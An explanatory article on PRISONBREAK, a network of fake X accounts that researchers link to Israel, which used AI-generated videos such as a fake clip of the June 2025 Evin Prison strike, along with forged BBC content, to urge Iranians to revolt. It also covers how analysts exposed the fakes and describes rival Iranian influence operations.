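# PRISONBREAK: the AI-driven influence operation urging Iranians to revolt, and the evidence that Israel ran it

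## The war, the information contest and the Citizen Lab report

PRISONBREAK is researchers' name for a network of 53 fake accounts on X whose operators posed as ordinary Iranians and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The operators made videos and images with artificial intelligence, forged news items, and passed off other people's protest footage as their own. Many of their posts were about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed the network on 2 October 2025 in its report *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025).

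Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, most likely ran the accounts. It could not "conclusively attribute" the network, and it did not name an agency or company. It gave a "medium-high" likelihood to the alternative that some part of the US government was responsible, and considered any third government unlikely. The judgement rests on circumstantial evidence from the timing and content of the posts and the working habits of the people who wrote them.

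The main dates are these:

- **February to December 2023.** The operators register the accounts and leave them almost silent. (The report's appendix gives one account, NPiruzi, a joining date of February 2025, which conflicts with the statement in the text that all of them date from 2023.)
- **January 2025.** Regular posting begins.
- **13 to 24 June 2025.** Israel and Iran fight what became known as the Twelve-Day War.
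- **23 June 2025.** Israel bombs Evin Prison in Tehran. One of the accounts posts a fake video of the strike while the bombing is reportedly still going on.
- **2 October 2025.** Citizen Lab publishes its report. The web version now carries the date 14 October.
- **January 2026.** Iranian security forces kill protesters during a nationwide wave of demonstrations.
- **28 February 2026.** The United States and Israel begin a new and larger war on Iran.
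- **April 2026.** The report attracts a second round of attention, when news stories set it beside AI-made testimony videos from an Israeli group called Generative AI for Good.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel regards Iran's nuclear programme as an existential threat. On 13 June 2025, after a decade of tension over the programme, Israel attacked nuclear facilities, military sites and infrastructure across Iran and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran responded with ballistic missiles and drones. The United States joined on 22 June by striking three nuclear facilities. Iran retaliated with a limited attack on an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

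Israel's declared aim was to degrade Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities. Whether it also hoped to bring down the government matters because PRISONBREAK served that aim. Fittarelli and colleagues point out that the Israeli air force later hit oil installations and the national broadcaster, and that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, publicly called on Iranians to stand up to their rulers. His appeal does not prove that Israel also ran a covert campaign for revolt, but such a campaign would have been consistent with it.

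The ceasefire did not last into the following spring. By late January 2026, weeks of protest had spread to all 31 of Iran's provinces as the currency collapsed and food prices soared, according to *Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line against Tehran. The state put the protests down by force. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe cleaning crews washing blood from Tehran streets and checkpoint guards searching phones and detaining anyone carrying protest footage. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a monitoring group, has since compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown, with names.

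The United States and Israel then attacked Iran on 28 February. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Eight months earlier, the PRISONBREAK accounts had urged Iranians to shout for his death from their balconies.

That war has not fully ended. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2026, but the fighting has since eased and resumed more than once. In July, after weeks of bombardment over Iranian fire at shipping, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026) treated three days without reported attacks as progress. Talks with Qatari mediators around the start of November produced altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). As of early December, talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though at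 a lower intensity than in the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US navy is blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, and continues to claim attacks on ships there. Most of what has been written about PRISONBREAK since February 2026 was therefore written during a war between the states concerned.

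### Evin Prison

Evin is the jail in Tehran where the Islamic Republic holds many of its political prisoners, and the government's opponents see it as a symbol of how the state treats dissent. Former inmates and rights groups have long reported solitary confinement and torture there. The government also holds dual and foreign nationals in Evin as bargaining chips with other countries, a practice critics call hostage diplomacy. A video of its gates blowing open would therefore have a symbolic meaning for Iranians that footage of a burning missile depot would lack.

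Israeli aircraft struck the complex on 23 June 2025, the day before the ceasefire. Human Rights Watch estimates that the attack took place between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. local time. The Israeli military confirmed it the same day, calling it a "targeted strike" on a "symbol of oppression for the Iranian people". Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, presented it as a response to Iran's targeting of civilians and linked it to a call for liberation.

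Rights organisations rejected this. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the strikes "unlawfully indiscriminate" and an apparent war crime, since it found no evident military target in a place believed to hold more than 1,500 prisoners, many of them activists and dissidents whom Iran had no right to detain. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2025) goes further, describing the attack as deliberate and calling for a criminal investigation. Using verified video, satellite images and interviews with witnesses and prisoners' families, Amnesty found extensive damage in at least six places across the complex. It also stressed that the bombs fell during the working day. A group of Iranian human rights defenders, including the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Narges Mohammadi, who are unlikely to have sympathised with the jailers, also condemned the strike. The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives,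 and a building does not become one by being a symbol of oppression, so Israel's own description does little to help its legal case.

The death toll is less certain than the strike itself. The usual figure, 80, comes from the Iranian authorities. Human Rights Watch attributed its figure of "at least 80" to official Iranian statements and listed prisoners, visiting relatives and prison staff among the dead. Amnesty wrote of scores of civilians killed and injured. Iran could have inflated the number because it was at war or understated it out of embarrassment about its prisons, so 80 is best read as its official count.

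Nobody freed the prisoners, and security forces took control of Evin that afternoon. They moved the inmates to other jails and brought them back in August. Human Rights Watch accused Iran of ill-treating survivors of the attack and holding them in overcrowded, filthy conditions. It also accused Iran of refusing to disclose where some of them were, including Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian doctor under sentence of death.

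### Influence operations on both sides

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, often with its source hidden. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tracks covert influence operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) defines these by deception about who is behind the effort or what they intend. The basic tool on social media is the inauthentic account, which is presented as belonging to someone who does not exist or does not run it. The account's invented identity, including its name, photograph, biography and manner, is called a persona.

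Iran runs such operations at home and abroad, and there have been many examples in 2026. The closest counterpart to PRISONBREAK is one that FDD described in January, which used the same platform to send the same audience the opposite message. Accounts on X, probably tied to the Iranian state, paid lip service to economic hardship while calling the protests unlawful riots and, in the harsher posts, calling the protesters "seditionists". FDD is a committed opponent of the Iranian government, and it called the link to the state only "likely".

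A better documented case came on 11 March, when Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, exposed at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that they tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's ruling system. The personas claimed to live in Texas, California, Venezuela, Chile, Scotland, England and Ireland. For months or years they posted about topics such as immigration raids or Scottish independence, and real Scots and Irish people talked to them. After 28 February they switched to posting footage of Iranian strikes and AI-made pictures of wrecked American bases. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) recounts that a Persian character at the start of a hashtag exposed one supposed Briton. The Jerusalem Post reported that metadata connected eight of the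 nine Instagram accounts to Iran.

In the third case, in October, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran. Their users had invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles under those bylines in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation's impact four on its six-point scale.

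Foreign influence operations have also targeted Israelis. Israel's state comptroller, who audits the government, found the country's preparations against foreign influence "fundamentally deficient". *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) recounts one episode from the comptroller's findings, in which Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah tried to cause panic in September 2024 by sending some five million text messages telling Israelis to take shelter at once.

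Outsiders know less about Israel's own operations, and Fittarelli and colleagues concede that little has come out about campaigns run directly by the Israeli government, army or intelligence services. Journalists and platforms have mostly exposed operations by private companies. Two of these, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, sold covert influence campaigns to clients around the world, used advanced technology to run them and advertised past or present connections to Israeli intelligence. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted another Israeli operation, whose staff used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to make up personas (Michigan Public, 2024). Journalists have reported a separate Persian-language campaign in favour of Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah.

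Firms in Israel were selling the skills behind PRISONBREAK well before 2025, and some boasted of friends in the intelligence services. These precedents do not connect any of the firms to this network, and Citizen Lab did not claim a connection.

AI made text and images cheaper to produce but helped less with distribution, which was the main obstacle according to Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI and was quoted in a 2024 story carried by Michigan Public. Because content can't change minds if nobody sees it, researchers distinguish organic engagement, the views, likes and shares of real users acting on their own, from purchased engagement, which firms sell and deliver through accounts they keep for the purpose. PRISONBREAK's operators often posted to X Communities, topic groups where a single post can reach all the members, and the researchers suspect that they also paid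 for promotion.

### Citizen Lab, Clemson and their method

Citizen Lab is part of the Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy in Toronto. The lab's director, Ronald Deibert, co-wrote the report. Over 25 years, the lab has published more than 180 reports on digital threats to human rights and democracy, including earlier work on Iranian disinformation.

The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina was the first to spot PRISONBREAK. Darren Linvill, its co-director, and his team noticed 37 X accounts that were active at the same hours, used the same software and posted identical strings of hashtags. Linvill passed the accounts to Citizen Lab and became a co-author of its report. His other work includes *From Texas to Tehran*, and the hub's *Media Forensics Hub Reports* include studies of Chinese and Russian operations. That record makes it hard to dismiss the finding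 as the work of people with a grievance against Israel, though the researchers could still have identified the wrong culprit.

The team used open-source investigation, which relies only on publicly available material such as posts, metadata and satellite images. They gathered most of it by hand, including the accounts' creation dates, biographies, links, followers and partly masked email addresses. For bulk data, they relied on Clemson's access to X through an authorised third party.

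They also examined the images and videos for signs of AI. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen. Deepfakes often contain traces of how they were made, such as misshapen hands, crowds that slide along as one block, or a picture that loops while the sound does not. AI enhancement, by contrast, is the retouching of a real photograph of something that existed. People who want to discredit a genuine picture have reason to blur the two. They benefit from the "liar's dividend", a term scholars have used since 2018 for the advantage a wrongdoer gains when the existence of fakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss.

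Fittarelli and colleagues used a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to assess who ran the operation. The analyst lists the rival explanations, scores each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This guards against collecting only evidence that supports a first hunch, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. The researchers acknowledged that X restricts outside researchers' access to the account data that could have identified the operators.

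## The fake video of the Evin Prison strike

The network's best-known post is a fake six-second video of an explosion blowing apart the gates at the entrance to Evin Prison. It is grainy and black and white, like security camera footage. @KarNiloufar, the oldest of the 53 accounts, posted it shortly after noon on 23 June 2025. About an hour later Israel's foreign minister posted it too, and news organisations in Europe, North America and Asia ran it as a recording of the attack. The real attack did wreck the main gate, which helps explain why so many people believed the video.

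### The sequence on 23 June

The table lists the events in order, in Tehran time, which is three and a half hours ahead of UTC. Human Rights Watch worked out when the strikes took place from satellite images, heat readings, informed sources and the first reports and videos online. Post times given to the second come from the ID number that X assigns to every post, and the other post times come from Fittarelli and colleagues.

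| Tehran time | Event | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11:17 | Start of the period in which the strikes took place | Human Rights Watch |
| 11:52:36 | @kavehhhame, a PRISONBREAK account, announces an explosion at Evin in a text post | Post ID |
| About 12:00 | Mohammad Nourizad, a political prisoner, tells relatives by phone that "they just hit us again" | Human Rights Watch |
| 12:05:43 | @KarNiloufar posts the fake video of the gate | Post ID and metadata |
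| 12:06:37 | An account outside the network posts what appears to be real footage of the aftermath | Post ID |
| 12:09 | @TelAviv_Tehran, an account that openly uses an AI-generated presenter, posts an AI-generated video of the prison on fire; a PRISONBREAK persona claims to have heard the explosions | Fittarelli and colleagues |
| 12:18 | End of the period in which the strikes took place | Human Rights Watch |
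| 12:33 | Another persona claims to have heard the explosions | Fittarelli and colleagues |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners | Fittarelli and colleagues |
| 13:10:22 | Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister, posts the gate video | Post ID |
| By about 13:18 | @KarNiloufar posts a second, edited video about Evin | Fittarelli and colleagues |
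| 13:21 | Israel Katz, Israel's defence minister, confirms on X that Israel has struck the prison | Human Rights Watch |
| 14:31:39 | @TelAviv_Tehran posts the gate video as well | Post ID |

Human Rights Watch gives one time range for the strikes on the whole complex and no separate time for the bomb that hit the main gate, so the fake video could have been posted before or after the explosion it purported to show. The timing of @kavehhhame's text post is easier to explain, because it appeared 35 minutes into the period of the strikes, when many people in northern Tehran could have heard explosions.

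The earliest video of the attack that Fittarelli and colleagues found from an account outside the network went up 54 seconds after the fake. They could have missed an earlier one, and they compared only posts on X. People in Tehran were also sending recordings privately. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, received one over WhatsApp that day. It showed smoke over the prison, filmed from a nearby flat, and came with the message "They are trying to open Evin", according to Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*. Genuine footage was probably slow to get out, because Iran had cut off most of the internet by 18 June and connections had only partly resumed on 21 June.

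The calls to march on the prison began 18 minutes after the strikes ended. The accounts assured readers that "the attack will end now" and "the area is safe". @KarNiloufar's second video had a caption with the same appeal. The video combined AI-generated pictures with apparently real footage of security officers abusing detainees. Fittarelli and colleagues saw signs of professional editing in it.

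The assurance of safety was reckless, whoever wrote it. Two political prisoners said that by 2 p.m. inmates had pulled 15 to 20 bodies from the rubble. According to Human Rights Watch, Iran's police announced the next day that their bomb squad had disposed of two undetonated "missiles" on the prison grounds.

*Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, a New York Times article by Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, differs from this sequence. It reports that Persian-language posts foreshadowed the attack and urged Iranians to free the prisoners "in the hours before" the bombing, but it quotes none of those posts. The earliest post about an explosion that Citizen Lab found from the network dates from 11:52, and the earliest call to march from 12:36. The reporters may have seen posts from accounts outside the network, or they may have had the wrong time for the bombing, since they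 wrote a month before Human Rights Watch published its estimate. Posts from hours earlier would be much stronger evidence of advance knowledge than anything in Citizen Lab's timeline, but the later times are safer to rely on until somebody produces those posts.

### How a post ID gives the time

X gives each post a unique ID that includes the time the post was created. In binary, the last 22 digits of the ID distinguish posts created in the same millisecond, and the digits before them count the milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the fraction removes the last 22 digits. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts the result to Unix time, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which any computer can turn into a date.

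The calculation for the two posts that matter most runs as follows:

| Step | @KarNiloufar's video | Sa'ar's post |
|---|---|---|
| Post ID | 1937067028885770497 | 1937083300373541216 |
| Divide by 2^22 and drop the fraction | 461,832,768,651 | 461,836,648,076 |
| Add 1,288,834,974,657 | 1,750,667,743,308 | 1,750,671,622,733 |
| UTC, 23 June 2025 | 08:35:43 | 09:40:22 |
| Tehran time | 12:05:43 | 13:10:22 |

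The two results are 64 minutes and 39 seconds apart (3,879,425 milliseconds). The time for @KarNiloufar's post matches, to the second, the timestamp that Fittarelli and colleagues found in the post's metadata.

X's servers assign each post's ID and users cannot choose it, so the operators could not have backdated the post. Anyone who has the link can calculate when it was posted, even after X or the user has deleted it. The ID gives only the time of posting, so a video posted at 12:05 could have been made minutes or months earlier.

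### How analysts identified the fake

*Fact check* (2025), published on 27 June by the German international broadcaster DW, contains the most detailed public analysis of the video. DW found a photograph of the prison entrance that matches the video even in small details. The Persian service of Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster, ran the photograph in May 2023, and it seems to come from an X post published that January. It shows a wider view than the video, so a forger could have cropped it to produce the video's frame.

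In both pictures the same tiles are missing to the left of the entrance, and the same bare shrubs stand in the lower right corner. The shrubs are the stronger evidence that the video is fake, because a security camera in Tehran could not have filmed them bare in late June. Other summer pictures of Evin show them in dense leaf, and news-agency photographs of the real damage, taken that week, show leafy trees and bushes.

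Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar view on 24 June, the day after the attack. He wrote on LinkedIn that heavy compression made the video hard to analyse, but that someone had more likely fed the photograph into an image-to-video generator. Such a tool turns a single still picture, usually with a written instruction, into a few seconds of video. That would explain why the tiles missing in the old photograph are also missing in the new video.

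CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* reports that experts also noticed an incorrect sign above the door and inconsistencies in the explosion. CBS does not specify what was wrong with the sign. AI generators often garble lettering, but an old photograph could also show a sign that the prison has since replaced, so the sign is weaker evidence than the shrubs.

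WITNESS also checked the video, and Alimardani and Gregory, who both work there, report that it contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a WITNESS service that brings in outside experts to examine suspected deepfakes, supported the finding that AI was probably involved. The 2021 date does not match DW's. Editors reuse stock pictures of prisons for years, so the 2021 article could have carried the same photograph, in which case the X post of January 2023 was not its origin. The two teams may also have matched the video to different pictures of the gate. Either way, the image was at least two years old at the time of the strike.

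BBC Persian also called the video "fabricated". The post that Fittarelli and colleagues cite for this went up at 23:16 Tehran time on 25 June, according to the same calculation from its ID. DW lists fact-checks by the French newspaper Libération, the Belgian broadcaster VRT and ABC News in Australia that reached the same conclusion.

These verdicts are not all independent. Farid co-founded GetReal Security, which Myers and colleagues credit with flagging the video first, so his opinion and the company's count as one. Several of the fact-checkers may have looked at the same photograph because a colleague elsewhere had already found it. But readers can repeat the comparison by putting the two pictures side by side, without having to trust an expert or software.

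Detection software would have struggled with this video. Automatic detectors search for statistical patterns that generators leave in an image, and compression wipes out much of that detail. Alimardani and Gregory warn that most detectors do badly on low-quality social media copies, and that a journalist can learn little from a score such as "73 percent" without knowing how reliable the tool is. DW notes that the poor quality also made the "security camera" story plausible, and that the switch from colour to black and white made the original harder to find with a reverse image search.

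Without a source photograph, specialists could not agree on whether another video from the same war was fake. On 15 June Iranian state media circulated a recording of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran, showing a bombed apartment building and damaged cars. The strike and its victims were real. Some of the Response Force's tools found evidence of generative AI in the recording, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. Farid and BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, found no conclusive signs of fakery, and Alimardani and Gregory treat the case as unresolved. Because the same specialists disagreed here, their agreement about the Evin video is stronger evidence than it would be if they routinely endorsed one another.

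They were more certain that the video was fake than that AI had made it. DW wrote that the clip was "probably" AI-generated, Alimardani and Gregory wrote "likely", and Farid wrote "more likely". This caution is sensible because, although the old photograph shows that the scene is not a recording from June 2025, a competent editor could have animated the photograph by hand with a stock explosion. An image-to-video tool is the simpler explanation, and nobody has offered evidence for another one.

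### Sa'ar's post and the news coverage

Sa'ar posted the video at 13:10, eleven minutes before Katz confirmed the attack. The military confirmed it several hours after the strikes. Sa'ar wrote that Israel had repeatedly warned Iran to stop targeting civilians, and ended with "Viva la libertad, carajo!" (roughly "Long live freedom, damn it!"), the slogan of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whom he tagged. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and the Jewish world, described the video as footage of the attack and reported that Sa'ar also attached a picture of the prison from before the strikes.

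Nobody has shown publicly where Sa'ar got the clip. It had been on X for more than an hour when he posted it, so he or his staff could have found it there, as journalists did. After he posted it, editors could attribute it to him instead of relying on an anonymous account. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran’s notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* presented the clip as "the moment" of the strike and cited Sa'ar's post as the source.

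At 13:46 Tehran time, 100 minutes after @KarNiloufar's post, the Indian news site Lokmat Times described the video as CCTV footage in *Israel Blows Up Evin Prison in Tehran in Latest Attack; Visuals Surface* (2025). Alimardani and Gregory say Sky News and the BBC shared it immediately. DW names The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD among the outlets that featured or referred to it. Fittarelli and colleagues link to a Newsweek story as an example of the press believing it was real.

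Editors had some reason to believe the video. Israel said it had bombed the prison, Iran's judiciary confirmed the attack, and the gate in the video looked like the gate in genuine pictures. The video also fitted an early Iranian account, in which state media, cited by Lokmat Times, said the strike had damaged only the front gate. But editors needed to check the footage itself, not just whether the strike had happened. A search for older pictures of the entrance could have exposed the problem that afternoon.

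By 27 June The New York Times, the BBC and ARD had deleted the footage and added disclaimers, according to DW. DW does not say when each of them acted, so the clip could have stayed up at any of the three for anything from a few hours to most of four days. In July Myers and colleagues acknowledged in The New York Times that the paper was among the organisations that had initially reported the video as real. The BBC's Persian service publicly rejected the video about 59 hours after it was first posted, although other parts of the corporation had shared it.

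As fact-checks of the video appeared that week, CBS News reported that neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on whether it was authentic.

### The clean blast and the real damage

The video shows a single explosion at one gate, and Alimardani and Gregory say it gives the impression of a clean precision strike. Al-Monitor's *'Nowhere to escape'* (2025) quotes Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, as saying it was "great to see that Israel has blown the doors off Evin prison". Activists in touch with prisoners were already describing destruction deep inside the complex.

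The real strike differed from the fake video even at the main gate. The bomb left a large crater beside the entrance and destroyed the adjacent visitors' information building, where families handed in clothing and medicine. Photographs taken after the site was cleared show only the western side of the gate standing. A witness outside told Human Rights Watch that several people lay injured and possibly dead, including young conscripts who guarded the entrance and helped visitors.

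The gate was also a small part of the attack. Evin covers 43 hectares, and Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites, some of them hundreds of metres apart. It could not confirm that a bomb had exploded at each site, because the first satellite images had low resolution and Iranian crews had begun clearing debris by 25 June. Forensic Architecture (2025), a London research group that reconstructs acts of state violence from images and spatial data, also published satellite images of destruction in different parts of the complex. It objected to media reports that called the attack "symbolic", a description it considered dehumanising to Iranians.

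The strikes hit the administrative building, killing five social workers and a social worker's five-year-old son. The strikes also burned part of the medical clinic and damaged the central kitchen. Prisoners dug a volunteer doctor, Saeedeh Makarem, out of the rubble, and surgeons later reattached her hand. Leila Jafarzadeh died at the prosecutor's office, where she had come to post bail for her husband. Mehrangiz Imenpour, a 61-year-old artist who lived nearby, was outside the prison.

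Early reports that Israel had spared the prisoners also proved wrong. On the day of the attack, JNS relayed a report from Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, that the cell blocks were unharmed. Human Rights Watch later found damage in or near several wards that held dissidents. A prisoner in Ward 4 said part of its ceiling and walls collapsed. Danial Moghaddam, a singer detained the day before, said walls and ceilings fell on inmates in the quarantine section for new arrivals.

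*'I thought it was the end of my life'*, a BBC Persian investigation published before the 2026 war, called the attack the deadliest Israeli strike for civilians on Iranian soil. A viewer who had seen only the six-second clip would have had no reason to expect any of this. Although the gate really was destroyed, the video misrepresented both the character of the attack and its appearance.

### The limits of the forensic evidence

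Forensic analysis can show that no camera recorded the explosion in the video, but it cannot identify who made the video. The photograph was on the open web, and image-to-video tools were easy to obtain by mid-2025. Alimardani and Gregory mention other fakes, pro-Iranian videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv, that still carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. None of the published analyses mentions a watermark on the Evin clip, and one would have identified the tool but not its user.

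When the video was made is almost as uncertain. The source photograph existed by January 2023, and the finished video existed by 12:05:43 on 23 June 2025. The state of the technology suggests a date late in that range. Farid told CBS News that a year earlier the tools could make a fairly photorealistic single image, whereas they could now produce full video with explosions. But nothing in the footage shows whether someone made it a week before the attack or in the 48 minutes after the first bombs could have fallen. The only evidence on whether the operators knew of the strike in advance is the timing of the posts.

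The earliest known poster of the video did not necessarily make it. Myers and colleagues report that the video appeared on Telegram as well as X, but Citizen Lab's minute-by-minute timeline covers only X. Within days of the attack, researchers at Clemson told CBS News that the X account which posted the video within minutes of the strike "bears marks of being inauthentic". Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, added that it was not clear who was behind the AI videos. To learn more, he and his colleagues had to study the accounts and their other posts.

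## The rest of the content: AI clips, forged news and recycled protest footage

The Evin video is the network's best-known fake, but the operators had been posting about the war for ten days before it and were still urging revolt months later. Much of this output needed no AI. The operators forged news stories, cropped other people's protest videos and dubbed chanting onto unrelated footage. Fittarelli and colleagues do not count the posts by technique. Excluding the Evin videos and a batch of clips from 13 June that they could not verify, they describe about ten items as made or probably made with AI, and about ten that relied on forged branding or reused material. They chose these examples to illustrate tactics, so the even split is weak evidence of the proportions in the whole output.

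### From chaos to water shortages

The dates below come from the posts and from the archived copies that Fittarelli and colleagues link to.

| Date (2025) | Message | What the accounts posted |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Iran is in chaos | At least nine posts with scenes of unrest, such as burning military vehicles |
| 15 June | Get your money out | Videos of bank queues turning into riots |
| 16 June | The leaders are running away | A forged BBC Persian article |
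| 20–22 June | Shout from your balcony at 8 p.m. | At least nine videos and 23 posts about people chanting |
| 23 June | Free the prisoners | The Evin videos and calls to march; more chanting; two false links to Afkar News |
| 24 June | Don't trust the ceasefire | Personas complaining of unpaid salaries; a film parody starring Khamenei |
| 25–26 June | The regime is finished | Pictures of Khamenei in an ambulance; two forged BBC Persian videos |
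| July onwards | The state is taking your water and power | AI clips about shortages; a fake protest song |

Between 15 and 23 June the accounts asked people to take increasing risks. They first asked people to queue at cash machines, which is legal, then to shout from their balconies for the supreme leader's death, which can lead to arrest, and then to go to a prison that had just been bombed, which could get them killed. Fittarelli and colleagues read the balcony posts as a build-up to the Evin video. The text post that announced the explosion at Evin carried the hashtag "8 o'clock cry", which the operators had been using for the balcony protests. This is weak evidence that they had planned the two together, because whoever wrote the post could have added the hashtag out of habit.

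After the ceasefire, the operators turned to real shortages. Iran was in a five-year drought, and in July officials warned that Tehran could run out of water within weeks. One post included a video quoting Banafsheh Zahraei, a water specialist, as saying that a major Tehran dam would be empty by the end of September. The operators mixed material like this with invented scenes.

### AI-generated clips

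The bank videos of 15 June came with claims that the state was "stealing our money to escape with its officials". CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* quotes another slogan, "This regime is the enemy of us, the people!" Images of a bank run can help start one, because people who believe others are emptying their accounts have a reason to rush to withdraw their own money. The clips could therefore have done damage even among Iranians with no interest in revolution.

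Fittarelli and colleagues report that at least two of the bank posts show signs of AI. In the example they show, one person's body blurs and loses its shape. They say only that this suggests AI, and their caution seems right because heavy compression can also smear a moving figure.

The evidence is much better for a music video that appears to show Mehdi Yarrahi, Toomaj Salehi and Shervin Hajipour, three famous Iranian singers, performing Hajipour's "Baraye" together. The song was an anthem of the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022–23. This version has new lyrics about the water crisis and other grievances, and a chorus that translates roughly as "revolution for life, revolution for hope, revolution for freedom". Somebody uploaded it on 13 August to a YouTube channel created the same day, and PRISONBREAK accounts were sharing it on X by the next day.

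Salehi's neck tattoo appears twice in one shot and is missing from another, and the researchers compared both shots with a real photograph of him. Video compression could not duplicate a tattoo. A man who looks like a second Hajipour walks backwards, and crowds slide along as a single block. Anyone who knows the original song can hear that the words are different.

All three singers live in Iran and have been to prison for supporting the protests. Salehi was severely tortured in prison, and a court sentenced him to death in April 2024, though the sentence was later overturned. The operators, posing as fellow Iranians, attributed a call for revolution to the three men, which is much more serious than what they had been jailed for.

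One clip about shortages, from early August, supposedly shows officials stealing resources. A wall moves unnaturally as a gate opens, and Fittarelli and colleagues say the video "appears to be" AI-generated. Another clip purports to show a digital billboard "from the streets of Spain" denouncing Iran's water crisis. The clip's makers laid AI-generated frames over the front of the Cine Callao, a well-known cinema in central Madrid, making it look as if people abroad were taking up the cause.

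Other AI clips were cartoons. In one, Khamenei steals water from a baby. In another, water bottles are attached to a timer like a bomb. A third restages the much-parodied scene from *Downfall*, the 2004 film about Hitler's last days, with Khamenei in Hitler's place and Revolutionary Guards around him. Viewers would not mistake these for recordings of real events, so they are AI propaganda but not deepfakes.

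The pictures of Khamenei in an ambulance are harder to assess, because Fittarelli and colleagues call them AI-generated without describing a flaw or identifying a source image. @azad_leylaas posted them on 25 June, and at least nine other accounts in the network reposted, quoted or replied to posts containing them.

### Forged news

On 16 June @KarNiloufar posted a screenshot of what looked like a BBC Persian article, claiming that 90 members of the regime had fled the country. According to the caption, the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes. That claim accounted for why nobody could find the article and implied that the BBC had withdrawn a true story. A BBC spokesperson later urged people to check links and URLs, which readers can't do with a screenshot.

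The two forged BBC Persian videos followed on 25 and 26 June. One summarised the war with scenes of heavy traffic and fuel shortages, and suggested that the regime's officials and allies had abandoned it. The other, titled "Special daily summary of the attack on the regime's repressive forces", included the network's fake video of the Evin gate. The real BBC Persian publicly rejected the Evin video on the night of 25 June, at about the time the operators were using the broadcaster's name to make it look authentic.

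The BBC told the researchers that it had published neither the article nor the videos. This makes the BBC forgeries the most certain finding about the network's content, because it doesn't depend on interpreting blurred images.

The evidence on Afkar News, an Iranian news site, is less direct. On the evening of 23 June, two accounts posted links to the site with screenshots of headlines. One headline announced the destruction of the Sarallah command, described as the centre of the Revolutionary Guards' "suppression mechanism" in Tehran. The other read "Mr. Khamenei – Why have you been silent?" Neither link leads to an article, and the researchers found no archived copies. They don't report asking Afkar News about the headlines.

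An outlet working under Iranian censorship would have been very unlikely to publish either headline, so the dead links probably don't lead to pages that the site deleted. The post IDs also show that @firoz_soltani and @Nimassshahbaz posted their separate Afkar stories 52 seconds apart, which Fittarelli and colleagues do not mention. Two strangers are very unlikely to have found different vanished articles from the same site within a minute of each other.

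### The "8 o'clock cry"

Iranians had shouted slogans from their balconies at night in earlier protests, and the network tried to revive the practice. Almost all of its videos of the chanting were low-quality clips in which slogans could be heard but nobody could be seen shouting.

The operators timed the posts to look spontaneous. At 19:04 Tehran time on 20 June, @leila_farhadi called people to their balconies. Fittarelli and colleagues link to six of the chanting videos, posted on four evenings from 20 to 23 June, and the post IDs show that all six went up between 20:48 and 21:03. A resident who had filmed the neighbours at eight and then found a working connection might have posted at about that time, but at least five of the six videos were not genuine recordings of that evening's chanting.

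Three were other people's videos, which the personas presented as scenes from their own neighbourhoods:

- @amirhosstav's video of 21 June had been on X since 15 June. The copy is cropped and its colours are enhanced, but the roof, the light source, the foliage and an antenna all match.
- @Eldenminareza's video of 23 June had appeared on another account on 18 June.
- @nnikafaz43's video, also from 23 June, matches one that VOA Farsi, Voice of America's Persian service, had shared on 17 June. Fittarelli and colleagues describe @nnikafaz43 as a PRISONBREAK account, yet it is missing from their list of the 53.

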